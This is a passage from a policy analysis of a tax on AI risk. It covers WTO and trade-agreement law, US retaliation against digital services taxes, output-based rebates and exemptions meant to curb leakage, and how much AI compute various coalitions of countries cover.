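Trade law would probably allow a charge that treats domestic and foreign AI alike, but a charge with lower rates for some models or countries would be harder to defend. Nobody appears to have tested a charge on AI risk at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so these conclusions rely on older cases about gambling, shrimp and chemicals. The American reaction probably matters more than whether the charge is legal, because the United States has threatened very high tariffs over taxes on its technology companies.

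### Goods or services?

WTO members follow one treaty for goods, the GATT, and another for services, the GATS. An AI chip is a good. An online chatbot and the rental of a foreign data centre are probably services. Downloaded model weights could be either. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, notes that WTO members began to examine electronic commerce in 1998 and still haven't settled whether electronic transmissions are goods or services.

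The GATT bans tax discrimination against any imported product, but the GATS bans it only for services that a country has listed in its commitments. A country that hasn't listed the relevant services could tax foreign AI services more heavily than domestic ones, as long as it treated all foreign countries the same.

Many of these lists date from the 1990s, but their entries can cover newer services. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda complained about American laws that stopped foreign websites from taking bets from people in the United States. The United States replied that it had never meant to open its gambling market, and its list mentioned only "other recreational services (except sporting)". The WTO's appeals judges ruled in 2005 that this entry included gambling. Many countries have listed data processing, and a foreign developer could argue that this includes running an AI model.

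### Chips and other goods

Under Article II:2(a) of the GATT, a country may charge an import the equivalent of its internal tax on a like domestic product. If Home taxes a 40,000 dollar chip from a local factory at 20 percent, it may collect 8,000 dollars on the same chip from Taiwan. Under the national treatment rule in Article III, it may not tax imports more than like domestic products. A charge that failed these conditions might count as a customs duty, and many countries promised in the 1996 Information Technology Agreement not to put duties on chips.

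Trade law is less clear on whether Home could charge an imported car for the training behind its AI. Article II:2(a) also covers taxes on the materials that went into a product. In 1987 a GATT panel let the United States tax imported chemicals to match its tax on their raw materials, whether the tax was meant to raise revenue or to pay for pollution. But training computation, unlike those raw materials, is not a physical ingredient of the product. The EU's carbon border charge raises the same question, because the carbon dioxide emitted in making steel isn't in the steel. Russia opened a WTO dispute over that charge in May 2025.

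### AI services

Under the GATS, the most-favoured-nation rule forbids a country from favouring one foreign country's services over another's, unless it has listed an exemption. The national treatment rule forbids it from favouring its own suppliers in the sectors it has listed. The charge could take several forms, each with different weaknesses.

| Form of the charge | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|
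| The same tax on all AI sales in Home | All the large sellers may be foreign |
| A training tax on domestic developers and a matching charge on foreign ones | Only foreign developers face the second charge, including its default values |
| A lower rate for models that do well in safety tests | Competing models may count as alike |
| An exemption for countries with recognised laws | It treats foreign countries differently |

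The matching charge usually favours foreign developers. In the running example, the domestic developer pays 200 million dollars and its foreign rival pays 40 million. But a foreign developer without verified records could face a default charge far higher than its actual training justified, and it would complain if domestic developers never faced one.

A discount for safer models raises the question of whether safer and riskier models are "like" products. Two chatbots that answer the same questions and compete for the same customers look alike, even if one is much more dangerous. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the appeals judges accepted that a health risk can make two products unlike, partly because buyers care about it. A hospital might well care whether a chatbot harms patients, but it has less reason to care whether the developer could lose control of its next model, because that harm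 would fall mostly on other people. The case for treating two models as unlike is therefore weakest for the risks that most need a tax.

If the models are alike and foreign ones mostly get the higher rate, Home can't defend the difference by pointing to its good intentions. In a 2016 case about Argentina's financial rules, the appeals judges held that a government's reasons don't excuse worse treatment at this stage, though those reasons do count under the treaty's exceptions.

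### What the exceptions demand

Both treaties have exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health. The GATS adds one for public order, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. An engineered virus would fit either exception. The GATS exception for taxes helps less, because it excuses unequal treatment of foreign suppliers only for the collection of direct taxes, such as income taxes, and a charge on computation isn't a direct tax. The security exceptions are also narrow. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel said judges may check whether there really is a war or other emergency in international relations.

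In the gambling case, the judges weighed the importance of the laws' aim, how much the laws contributed to it and how much they restricted trade. They also asked whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The United States passed this test. The judges rejected the argument that it should have negotiated with Antigua first, because talks might not have produced a solution.

The judges in the asbestos case accepted that a government need not quantify a health risk, so Home wouldn't have to prove whether the chance of disaster is one in 5,000 or one in 500,000. A foreign government could still argue that the charge achieves too little, because it adds only 4 cents to each extra dollar spent on training and some activity leaks abroad. That government would probably propose compulsory safety audits instead. Home would need to explain why audits alone don't give developers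 enough reason to cut the remaining risk.

Even a necessary measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. The United States failed this test because one of its laws seemed to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take online bets on horse races. Home would risk failing it too if it exempted a state-owned laboratory or set a size threshold just high enough to spare every domestic developer.

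The shrimp case of 1998 shows the danger of judging whole countries. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that didn't require their fishermen to use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. The appeals judges accepted the aim of protecting turtles, but objected to several features of the ban:

- It required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever their own conditions.
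- The United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others.
- It turned away shrimp caught with the right device if the country as a whole had no certificate.

The last feature closely resembles charging a careful AI developer the full rate because its government has no recognised safety law. The United States then changed its rules to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and made a serious effort to negotiate, and in 2001 the judges approved the revised ban. Home should therefore test individual models, accept different ways of reaching the same level of safety, and offer every country the same chance to negotiate.

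The judges also noted that the turtles migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a connection to harm done elsewhere. A virus or an escaped AI system could similarly reach Home. Home would find it harder to defend multiplying the tax rate by five so that its sales bear the cost of harm to the whole world, because the shrimp case left open whether a country may use trade measures to protect people with no connection to it.

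### Customs duties on data

From 1998, WTO members agreed, for about two years at a time, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. This moratorium lapsed in March 2026, when ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Brazil and Turkey wanted two more years, while the United States wanted nearly five. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but a General Council meeting in October produced no decision, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026).

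The moratorium had lapsed twice before, after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, and members later restored it. Even while it was in force, a country couldn't bring a WTO case solely because another country had broken it. Jose suggests that the difficulty of collecting such duties did more to prevent them than the moratorium did.

Members also disagreed about what the moratorium covered. India and South Africa supported the view that countries could tax the content of a transmission but not the signal that carried it. The United States and many others thought the moratorium covered both. The EU has long held that many transmissions are services, which don't bear customs duties anyway.

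None of these readings clearly covers an internal tax that Home collects from registered foreign sellers, as it would collect VAT. Jose suggests that any workable duty on digital services might be an internal tax, and so outside WTO rules. But WTO rules would still cover an internal tax on AI services, because national treatment under the GATS applies to internal taxes too. The distinction between an internal tax and a customs duty still helps Home. The safest design is a tax on all AI sales in Home, because a charge that only foreigners pay looks more like a customs duty. Calling the tax a "border charge" in the statute would be a mistake for the same reason.

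Meanwhile, an electronic commerce agreement among 67 WTO members is meant to permanently ban customs duties on both the signal and its content. Other members have blocked it from becoming part of WTO law, and the United States insists that it isn't a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). A separate pledge not to impose customs duties, which includes the United States, began on 8 May with 19 members, according to Digital Policy Alert's *19 World Trade Organization members committed not to impose customs duties*. Jose counts 23 by the end of the month.

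Bilateral and regional agreements may limit Home more. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bans customs duties and "fees, or other charges" connected with importing digital products. It allows internal taxes but requires equal treatment for like digital products from the other two countries. It also generally stops governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of sale, with an exception for specific inspections. A country with a similar agreement would have to write its audit rules to fit that exception.

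Jose also cites an analysis of recent American tariff deals with nine partners, which found that the United States sought promises on digital services taxes and equal treatment by threatening higher tariffs on other goods. Some of these deals may lack the usual exceptions. If Home had signed one that did, it might be unable to defend the charge on grounds of public order or health.

### Rulings without a final appeal

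The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A panel can still rule, but the losing side can leave the case unresolved by appealing. The EU, China, Japan and several other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States hasn't joined them.

If the United States won a WTO case against the charge, Home could appeal and keep collecting it. But Home would also have little remedy if the United States put illegal tariffs on its exports. In 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules, but the United States appealed and kept the tariffs in place.

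Small countries had limited power to enforce rulings even when the WTO's dispute system worked. After Antigua won the gambling case, the WTO authorised it to suspend up to 21 million dollars a year in protection for American intellectual property. The United States still didn't open its market to Antigua's betting sites.

### What happened to digital services taxes

Digital services taxes, which usually take a few percent of large online companies' local revenue, are the closest political precedent for an AI charge because many of the largest payers are American.

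The United States has usually responded under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs when officials find a foreign practice "unreasonable" and a burden on American commerce. The practice doesn't have to break any trade agreement, so a charge that passed every test above could still lead to tariffs.

| Year | Tax | American response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–21 | France, 3 percent | Announced 25 percent tariffs on 1.3 billion dollars of goods | The United States suspended the tariffs before they took effect, and France kept the tax |
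| 2021 | Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey | Announced 25 percent tariffs on about 2 billion dollars of goods | The United States suspended the tariffs at once, then dropped them during talks on a global tax deal |
| 2025 | Canada, 3 percent | President Trump broke off trade talks | Canada announced within days that it would cancel the tax |
| 2026 | Any country's tax | Trump threatened an immediate 100 percent tariff | The EU kept discussing a tax of its own |

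Trump made the 2026 threat in June, a day after the EU had ratified a trade deal with the United States (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*), so the deal evidently didn't settle the dispute over digital services taxes.

By then the president had lost his quickest way to carry out such a threat, because the Supreme Court had struck down his emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026. Section 301 is slower because it requires an investigation, findings, public comment and a hearing. The latest investigations, into excess manufacturing capacity, began on 11 March 2026 and led to proposed tariffs on 25 November. Hearings start on 25 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. A government considering an AI charge might therefore get nearly a year's warning of tariffs.

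The ruling has done less to limit the size of the tariffs. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* calculates that the November proposals cover economies with about 65 percent of foreign GDP, often at similar rates to before. The EU's rate would again be 15 percent. The law firm also quotes Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which argued that many other statutes let a president impose tariffs. One of them, Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, allows tariffs of up to 50 percent on countries that discriminate against American commerce. So a large tariff is still possible, although an immediate 100 percent tariff would be hard to justify in court.

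The EU is now considering a digital tax despite these threats. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed it in November to help fund the next long-term budget. It would apply to companies with more than 750 million euros in worldwide revenue and at least 50 million in Europe, including Google, Meta and Amazon. The US State Department objected. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* lists France, Italy, Spain and Denmark as supporters and Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland as reluctant. Any member state could block the tax, because EU taxes need unanimity.

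The leaders met the day after Washington proposed its new tariffs. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said afterwards that the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*. But the leaders did not agree on the budget, so it is too early to say that the EU has held firm.

### Would the charge be a tariff in disguise?

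In the Tax Foundation paper *Tariffs by Another Name*, Cole argues that digital services taxes work much like tariffs. They apply to revenue rather than profit, to online businesses but not to their offline equivalents, and only to companies with large worldwide sales. The taxes make foreign services more expensive, and local firms that use those services bear part of the cost. Cole expects other countries to respond with similar taxes, which would hurt everyone. The paper also criticises an American tax on payments to foreign affiliates for causing many of the same distortions, so it isn't simply a defence of American companies.

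A charge on AI risk avoids some of these faults. Cole wants taxes to leave business decisions alone, but a corrective tax is meant to change them. Home would also tax its own developers as well as foreign ones. If it taxed only the first sale of each AI service, the tax wouldn't build up along the supply chain. An exemption based on how much computation was used to train a model would be easier to defend than one based on a company's worldwide revenue, because training computation has some connection to danger.

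Two of the faults remain. Home would use a developer's worldwide revenue to work out its share of the training, and Cole objects to taxes that depend on what a company does in other countries. The larger fault is that a country without frontier developers would collect almost all the money from foreigners. A domestic developer would pay the same, but American officials would probably treat the charge as another digital services tax, whatever its purpose.

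### Do market size and allies help?

Suppose five American developers each owe Home 40 million dollars a year, 200 million in total, and Home exports 40 billion dollars of goods a year to the United States. If the United States retaliated with an extra 5 percent tariff on those goods, the tariff would raise 2 billion dollars a year if trade didn't change. If Home's exporters bore half of that by cutting their prices, they would lose a billion dollars a year. If Home valued the charge at 200 million dollars a year, it would be worth adopting only if the chance of retaliation were below 20 percent.

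An extra tariff of 5 percent is realistic for the EU. The November proposals set the US tariff on EU goods at 15 percent but allow up to 20 if Washington finds the EU's trade commitments unsatisfactory, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). Although the proposals concern manufacturing rather than digital taxes, they would give American negotiators an easy way to raise tariffs in a wider dispute.

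Supporters of digital taxes reply that a large market can resist this pressure, because American companies earn too much in Europe to leave and American buyers would bear part of any tariff. The record fits this fairly well. Canada, which sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, dropped its tax within days, while France, which sends less than a tenth, kept its tax. But two countries aren't much evidence, and Britain and France also benefited from the 2021 truce.

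Joint action should help too, because American buyers can switch suppliers more easily when the United States puts tariffs on one country than when it puts them on 20 at once, which leaves them with fewer alternatives and higher prices. The EU also has a law, in force since December 2023, that lets it respond to economic threats by limiting the threatening country's services, investment and intellectual property. But the November proposals show that the United States is willing to put tariffs on most of its large trading partners at once.

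The dispute over the global minimum tax also shows the risk of retaliation. In 2025 Congress considered higher taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it thought unfair. It dropped the plan after the other G7 governments agreed to support the exemption from the minimum tax that American companies now have. An AI charge with the same exemption would not cover most of the leading developers.

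Other countries could also retaliate by limiting exports. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes with limits on American chip exports as well as tariffs. Similar limits on Home would leave its developers with fewer chips, which might reduce the risk they create but at a much higher cost than the tax.

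## Could rebates or exemptions limit leakage without a border charge?

Even without a charge on imports, a rebate can remove most of a developer's reason to leave Home, but it also removes most of the tax's pressure to build less AI. It works well for dangers that developers can reduce by taking more care, but badly for those that come from scale. Exemptions are simpler, but most of them also remove developers' reason to take care.

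### Returning the tax in proportion to sales

Suppose Home has two developers, each with a billion dollars in sales. It taxes them on assessed risk, then returns all the revenue to them in proportion to their sales. Economists call this an output-based rebate.

| | Riskier developer | Safer developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tax | $150 million | $50 million |
| Rebate | $100 million | $100 million |
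| Net result | Loses $50 million | Gains $50 million |

A developer with average risk would break even, so the tax would give it no reason to leave. The riskier developer would save 50 million dollars by leaving, rather than 150 million. Training abroad cost at least 100 million dollars extra in the earlier example, so this developer would stay too. Home must limit the rebate to models trained in Home, or developers could train abroad and still collect it.

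Each developer still gains by making its models safer, but by less than its tax falls. If the riskier one halves its risk per dollar of sales, its tax falls by 75 million dollars. But Home then has only 125 million to return, so the developer's rebate falls by 37.5 million and it keeps half of the saving. This matters for AI because so few frontier developers would share the rebate. Home could instead fix the rebate in advance at 10 cents per dollar of sales. The developer would then keep the full 75 million, and Home would have to cover the shortfall until it lowered the rebate rate.

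The fixed rebate removes most of the incentive to shrink. If the riskier developer cuts sales by 100 million dollars, it saves 15 million in tax but loses 10 million in rebate. The safer developer would save only 5 million in tax from the same cut and lose 10 million in rebate, so it has an incentive to grow.

If the rebate restores all the activity that Home would have lost, it also prevents all the growth abroad. The rebate then lowers world risk, compared with the tax alone, only if the tax alone would have raised it. The case for a rebate is strongest for a training run that would otherwise move abroad entirely, because keeping it in Home is worthwhile if the foreign site is even slightly riskier. Home would therefore like to give rebates only to developers that would otherwise leave, but every developer has a reason to say it would.

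### How rebates compare with border charges

Fischer and Fox (2012), in *Comparing policies to combat emissions leakage*, studied four additions to a carbon price: a charge on imports, a refund on exports, both together, and a rebate for all domestic production. They simulated heavy industry in the United States, Canada and Europe. The charge and refund together usually worked best, but rebates for the main manufacturing industries could achieve many of the gains. No ranking held in every case, and none of the four was certain to cut world emissions, because production that returns home also emits carbon.

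In their earlier working paper, *Comparing Policies to Combat Emissions Leakage* (2009), Fischer and Fox add that a rebate can work better than a border charge when trade rules limit what a country may charge on imports. They advise against rebates for energy producers, because these would weaken the incentive to save energy. Rebating a tax on training compute would raise the same problem, since the tax is partly meant to make developers use less compute.

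*Cost-effective unilateral climate policy design* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rosendahl, 2011) finds in its theoretical analysis that a rebate can work better than a charge on imports alone when few countries price carbon and buyers switch easily between domestic and foreign goods. The import charge leaves domestic firms with higher costs in foreign markets, where most of the customers are, while the rebate lowers their costs everywhere. But if buyers don't switch easily, a rebate can leave world emissions higher than the carbon price alone would.

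A one-country AI tax meets the first condition. The second is less certain, because customers seemed reluctant to switch models in 2025 but may have become more willing since. When Böhringer and colleagues tested three remedies in a larger model with real trade data, rebates ranked behind import charges and full border adjustment, and changing the main assumptions didn't alter the order.

None of these remedies was designed for leakage through world prices. ICAP notes that governments have no immediate tool against leakage through energy markets, and the same is largely true of leakage through the AI chip market. A rebate reduces leakage through chip prices, but only because developers in Home keep buying the chips.

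### The record of Europe's free permits

The EU has protected its industries in a similar way for two decades by giving them free carbon permits. Until 2012 it based the number of free permits mainly on past emissions. Since 2013 it has used a benchmark for each product, equal to the average emissions of the cleanest 10 percent of plants. Suppose the benchmark for a tonne of steel is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a plant emits 2. The plant gets three quarters of its permits free and buys the rest. If it becomes cleaner, it needs fewer permits but still gets the same number free, so it keeps the whole saving.

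Firms also made money from the free permits. A steelmaker that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it, so it has a reason to include the permit's value in the price of steel even though it paid nothing for the permit. *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS*, by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, estimates that 15 industries in 19 countries made 30 billion to more than 50 billion euros in extra profits from 2008 to 2019. Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) cites a slightly lower range, 26 to 46 billion, from the same research. De Bruyn (2021), in a presentation with the same title as CE Delft's study, reports that companies officially deny passing on the cost and call the research flawed. But power companies also passed on 40 to 100 percent of their carbon costs, according to *CO2 cost pass through and windfall profits in the power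 sector*.

A rebate on each current sale should produce smaller windfalls than the old permits did. Those permits depended mostly on past activity, so they left prices high and shareholders collected the windfall. A rebate makes each extra sale cheaper to supply, so competition should push prices down and pass much of the money to customers. But lower prices also lead customers to use more.

The effect on emissions was mixed too. Bruegel reports that industrial emissions fell by less than 9 percent between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30 percent in the energy sector, where most firms had to buy their permits. Steel and cement are also harder to clean up than electricity, so free permits explain only part of the gap. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) found that the benchmarks gave firms significant incentives to become more efficient, although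 the European Commission hadn't measured the effect.

The auditors were more critical of who got the permits. The EU's list of industries at risk of leaving covered 94 percent of industrial emissions and treated every industry on it alike. California and Québec instead divide industries into high, medium and low risk.

Free permits have also been hard to withdraw. The new border charge was supposed to replace them by 2034, but in July 2026 the Commission proposed delaying this to 2038, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) values the permits at tens of billions of euros a year and describes a plan to attach conditions to them. Thirteen industry associations want the permits to remain unconditional, partly because foreign competitors wouldn't face the same conditions (SteelOrbis'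 *European energy-intensive industries call for EU ETS reform*). If Home adopts a rebate for AI developers, it should put an end date in the law and expect the developers to fight that date.

### Free allowances for AI

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, adapts the EU's method to AI. They use the term "AI leakage" for companies relocating to avoid the cost of allowances, and they would prevent it by giving the allowances away. The scheme covers inference by companies that use more than a set amount of computation. A company's yearly allowance is

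allowance = operations performed × benchmark power per operation × assistance factor

The regulator can raise the assistance factor for companies that might leave or that use clean energy, and lower it for those that broke the rules. A company that uses less power per operation than the benchmark can sell its spare allowances, while a less efficient company has to buy more.

Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would perform fewer operations under the scheme. In their model, a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of the allowance it needs, and k describes how performance improves with computation. A company chooses

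- without the scheme: (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1)) operations
- with the scheme: (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)) operations

The second number is always smaller, but the proof treats the company's allowance as fixed. Under the allocation rule, a company that performs twice as many operations gets twice the allowance. Let g be the number of operations covered by the allowances it receives for each operation it performs. Another operation then costs a + b(1 − g), not a + b.

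For example, if k = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.44, computation falls by 17 percent with a fixed allowance. With an allowance tied to use, a company at the benchmark (g = 1) doesn't cut back, and a more efficient one (g = 1.2) increases its computation by about 5 percent. Basing allowances on a two-year average, as the EU does, would delay this effect but not remove it.

The scheme could still save energy, one of its two main aims along with helping academics and small companies compete. It isn't meant to price catastrophic risk, and it leaves out training because Bornstein and Bedi think capping it would harm research. A company could run a dangerous model on efficient chips and sell its spare allowances. To reduce AI risk, the scheme would have to base its benchmark on expected harm per unit of use.

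They also mention a refundable deposit, which a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. This might work for fairly common harms, but if a disaster has a one in 50,000 chance of happening, the developer's expected loss on a 200 million dollar deposit is only 4,000 dollars.

### When scale is the danger

If the danger comes from the size of a training run, whether the tax has any effect depends on how the rebate measures output. Suppose Home taxes training compute at 20 percent and returns the money in proportion to compute. Every developer then gets back what it paid, so the tax has no effect.

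Sales are a better measure, but developers train larger models so that they can sell more. If the rebate is 10 cents per dollar of sales, a developer that spends another $100 million on training and gains $150 million in sales as a result owes $20 million more in tax but receives $15 million more in rebates. The effective tax on that training is 5 percent instead of 20. The rebate also encourages the developer to lower its prices and distribute the model more widely, which is unhelpful if customers might misuse the model.

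Tokens are a worse basis for a rebate because they are cheap to produce. If Home returned 100 million dollars on 100 trillion tokens, developers would receive one dollar per million tokens. A developer that could generate a million tokens for less than a dollar would profit from producing text that nobody wanted.

A rebate on sales leaves the full tax on models that a company uses only internally, where some of the worst dangers arise. But a start-up with no sales yet would also pay the full tax, which would give its founders a reason to start the company abroad. Home could let new companies postpone the tax until they have customers.

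The case for a rebate is much stronger when harm depends on how careful companies are. If the main worry is that chatbots encourage vulnerable users to hurt themselves, Home needs safer conversations more than fewer ones. A rebate per dollar of sales rewards the company with the least harm per dollar and doesn't penalize it for selling more.

### Exemptions

Exempting small training runs spares universities but does little about leakage, because the developers most able to move are large. It also encourages developers to split large runs into smaller, exempt ones. If Home exempted runs below 600 million dollars, the developer could spend 500 million training a model and another 500 million continuing from its weights, and owe nothing. To prevent this, Home would have to count all the computation behind the finished model, including stages carried out by other companies.

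A tax-free allowance is better than an exemption with a sharp limit. Suppose Home doesn't tax the first 600 million dollars that each corporate group spends on training in a year. The developer with the billion-dollar run owes 20 percent of the remaining 400 million, or 80 million. That is less than the cost of moving, so it stays. It still pays 20 cents in tax on each extra dollar of training, so it has a reason to train less, which the output-based rebate largely removes. But the allowance doesn't help developers as much as the rebate does against foreign rivals, who can train larger models untaxed and win customers with them. It also exempts every developer that spends less than 600 million.

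Medical research and weather forecasting are obvious candidates for an exemption based on use, but a general model trained for doctors can also help someone planning an attack. Even ordinary products are hard to classify. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind search results counts as AI-related when those results indirectly produce data for training AI. Home could tax every large training run first and refund the tax if tests showed that the finished model was too narrow to be dangerous.

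Home could exempt sectors at risk of leakage. The EU identifies such industries by how much carbon they emit and how much they trade. A frontier developer with a large risk tax and four fifths of its sales abroad would easily pass a similar test. Home would then exempt the companies it most wanted to tax, and unlike a rebate, the exemption would give them no reward for becoming safer.

### When a rebate is the better choice

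A rebate is most attractive to a small country whose developers sell mainly abroad and whose government fears retaliation against a border charge. In the model by Böhringer and colleagues, outside countries clearly prefer rebates to border measures, and China loses no more from a carbon price with a rebate than from the carbon price alone. A rebate is not an option for a country without developers of its own.

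The rebate also leaves the government without revenue. Faivre and Cen say that funding AI oversight is one of the main reasons to tax AI. Home could keep a tenth of the 200 million dollars for inspections and return the rest, but this would give developers slightly more reason to leave.

Combining a full rebate with a border charge would protect developers in Home twice. Bruegel makes the same complaint about keeping free permits alongside the EU's carbon border charge. The Commission has proposed a narrower measure for exporters, a temporary fund that would repay part of their carbon costs where they face dirtier competitors abroad, according to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*.

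Home could likewise charge imported AI and pay its own developers a rebate only on exports. If both developers in the first example made four fifths of their sales abroad, each would get 80 million dollars at the fixed rate of 10 cents. The riskier one would pay 70 million net and the safer one would gain 30 million. A fixed rebate is better than refunding four fifths of each developer's own tax, because the riskier developer would save 75 million dollars by halving its risk, compared with only 15 million under the refund. But other governments might call the safer developer's gain an export subsidy, and neither developer would have much reason to train smaller models.

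## How many countries must price AI risk for the price to work?

If the total risk is the sum of the risks from each developer, the United States could reduce much of it by acting alone, because about three quarters of the world's AI computing power is located there. If the risk depends on the least careful developer, China would have to join as well. A group without the United States would cover few data centres, though the EU and other middle powers together have enough customers to influence developers. As of December 2026, no government appears to have proposed an international price on AI risk.

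### Where the computing power is

Coverage is the share of the world's frontier AI activity that falls under the tax. Nobody seems to measure it directly. The closest figures are for all AI computing power, and they depend on how researchers count it.

| | Large clusters by location, 2025 | New chips by destination, 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips by owner | Training by home of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
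| United States | About 75% | 72% | At least 71% | Nearly all, together with China |
| China | 15% | About 10% | About 11% | See above |
| EU | Under 5% | Part of the remaining 18% | Small | Very little |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf and all others | About 5% together | Part of the remaining 18% | Small | Very little |

The oldest of these location figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which describes Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal. The figures for the EU and the rest of the world come from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG. An anonymous dashboard, *US vs China*, says the underlying data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

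The newest figures on where AI chips go, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, use customs records and domestic production data. This works fairly well because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share is rising. It was between 60 and 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter.

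Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Its estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at 11 percent, but that is a share of electrical power rather than computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and American companies own many data centres abroad. The ownership data leave out smuggled chips.

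A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows developers in the United States and China with nearly all the estimated training computation for frontier models, though the database covers only selected models. In *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*, Keynes counts one European model among the 64 leading language models.

Most AI computing power doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, so a country's share of chips can differ a good deal from its share of frontier training. A country can also stay close to the frontier with a fairly small share of computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Measuring coverage by chips therefore makes a coalition without China look more complete than it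 is.

Shares could change within a few years. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent, which leaves 69 percent for the United States. Epoch AI is less optimistic about China's own production, and expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

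### Five coalitions

The next table uses the figures for new chips and, where needed, the EU's share of large clusters. The middle powers are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India, Brazil and the Gulf states. The American allies are the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. There are no good figures for AI sales by country, so the sales column uses each group's share of 2025 world income, from rounded International Monetary Fund data.

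The last column shows how much the world's chip purchases would fall if members cut theirs by 10 percent. These figures account only for leakage through chip prices and use the middle value for supply from earlier (n = 0.5, e = 1).

| Coalition | Computing power covered | Share of sales (rough) | Fall in world purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 26% | 4.6% |
| EU | Under 5% | 18% | Up to 0.2% |
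| EU and middle powers | 5 to 18% | 36% | 0.2 to 0.7% |
| United States and allies | 77 to 90% | 55% | 5.3 to 7.5% |
| United States and China | 82% | 43% | 6.0% |

The ranges are wide because the customs figures in these reports don't break down the remaining 18 percent by country. Some of it is in places such as Malaysia, which isn't in any of the five coalitions.

A larger coalition lowers world chip purchases more because its own cut is larger and fewer outside buyers remain to take the chips it gives up. The United States has at least 14 times the EU's computing power, but a 10 percent US cut lowers world purchases by more than 25 times as much as a 10 percent EU cut.

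By this measure, the United States might do better to price AI risk with its allies than with China. But China would add most of the frontier developers that a US tax doesn't cover, and the allies almost none.

A tax could reach some Chinese AI training even if China doesn't adopt one. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI computing power is in rented data centres abroad. For computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, the share is about a third, or the equivalent of 1.2 million H100 chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, according to a report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. If Malaysia and its neighbours taxed training on their territory, the tax would apply to Chinese developers there without China's agreement,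 at least until they moved the training home. The American rule of November 2026 may reduce these rentals anyway.

The EU's main influence comes from its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell in China, so the EU's 18 percent of world income is about 22 percent of their potential market. That is close to the example above, where Home accounts for one fifth of sales. The true figure may be lower, because American customers probably spend a larger share of their income on AI than European ones do.

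What share of sales would be enough to stop a very dangerous training run? In the earlier example, a run with a one in 5,000 chance of disaster costs 1 billion dollars, earns 2.4 billion and causes 2 billion dollars of expected harm. The developer gains 1.4 billion, which is less than the harm, so the world would be better off without the run.

Let s be the coalition's share of the model's sales. If the coalition charges only for its share of the harm, the developer owes 2s billion dollars and cancels the run when

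2s > 1.4, or s > 70 percent

If the coalition instead tries to collect the full 2 billion from its own market, the developer can withdraw and sell elsewhere. It then earns 2.4 × (1 − s) billion, which no longer covers the cost of training when

2.4 × (1 − s) < 1, or s > 58 percent

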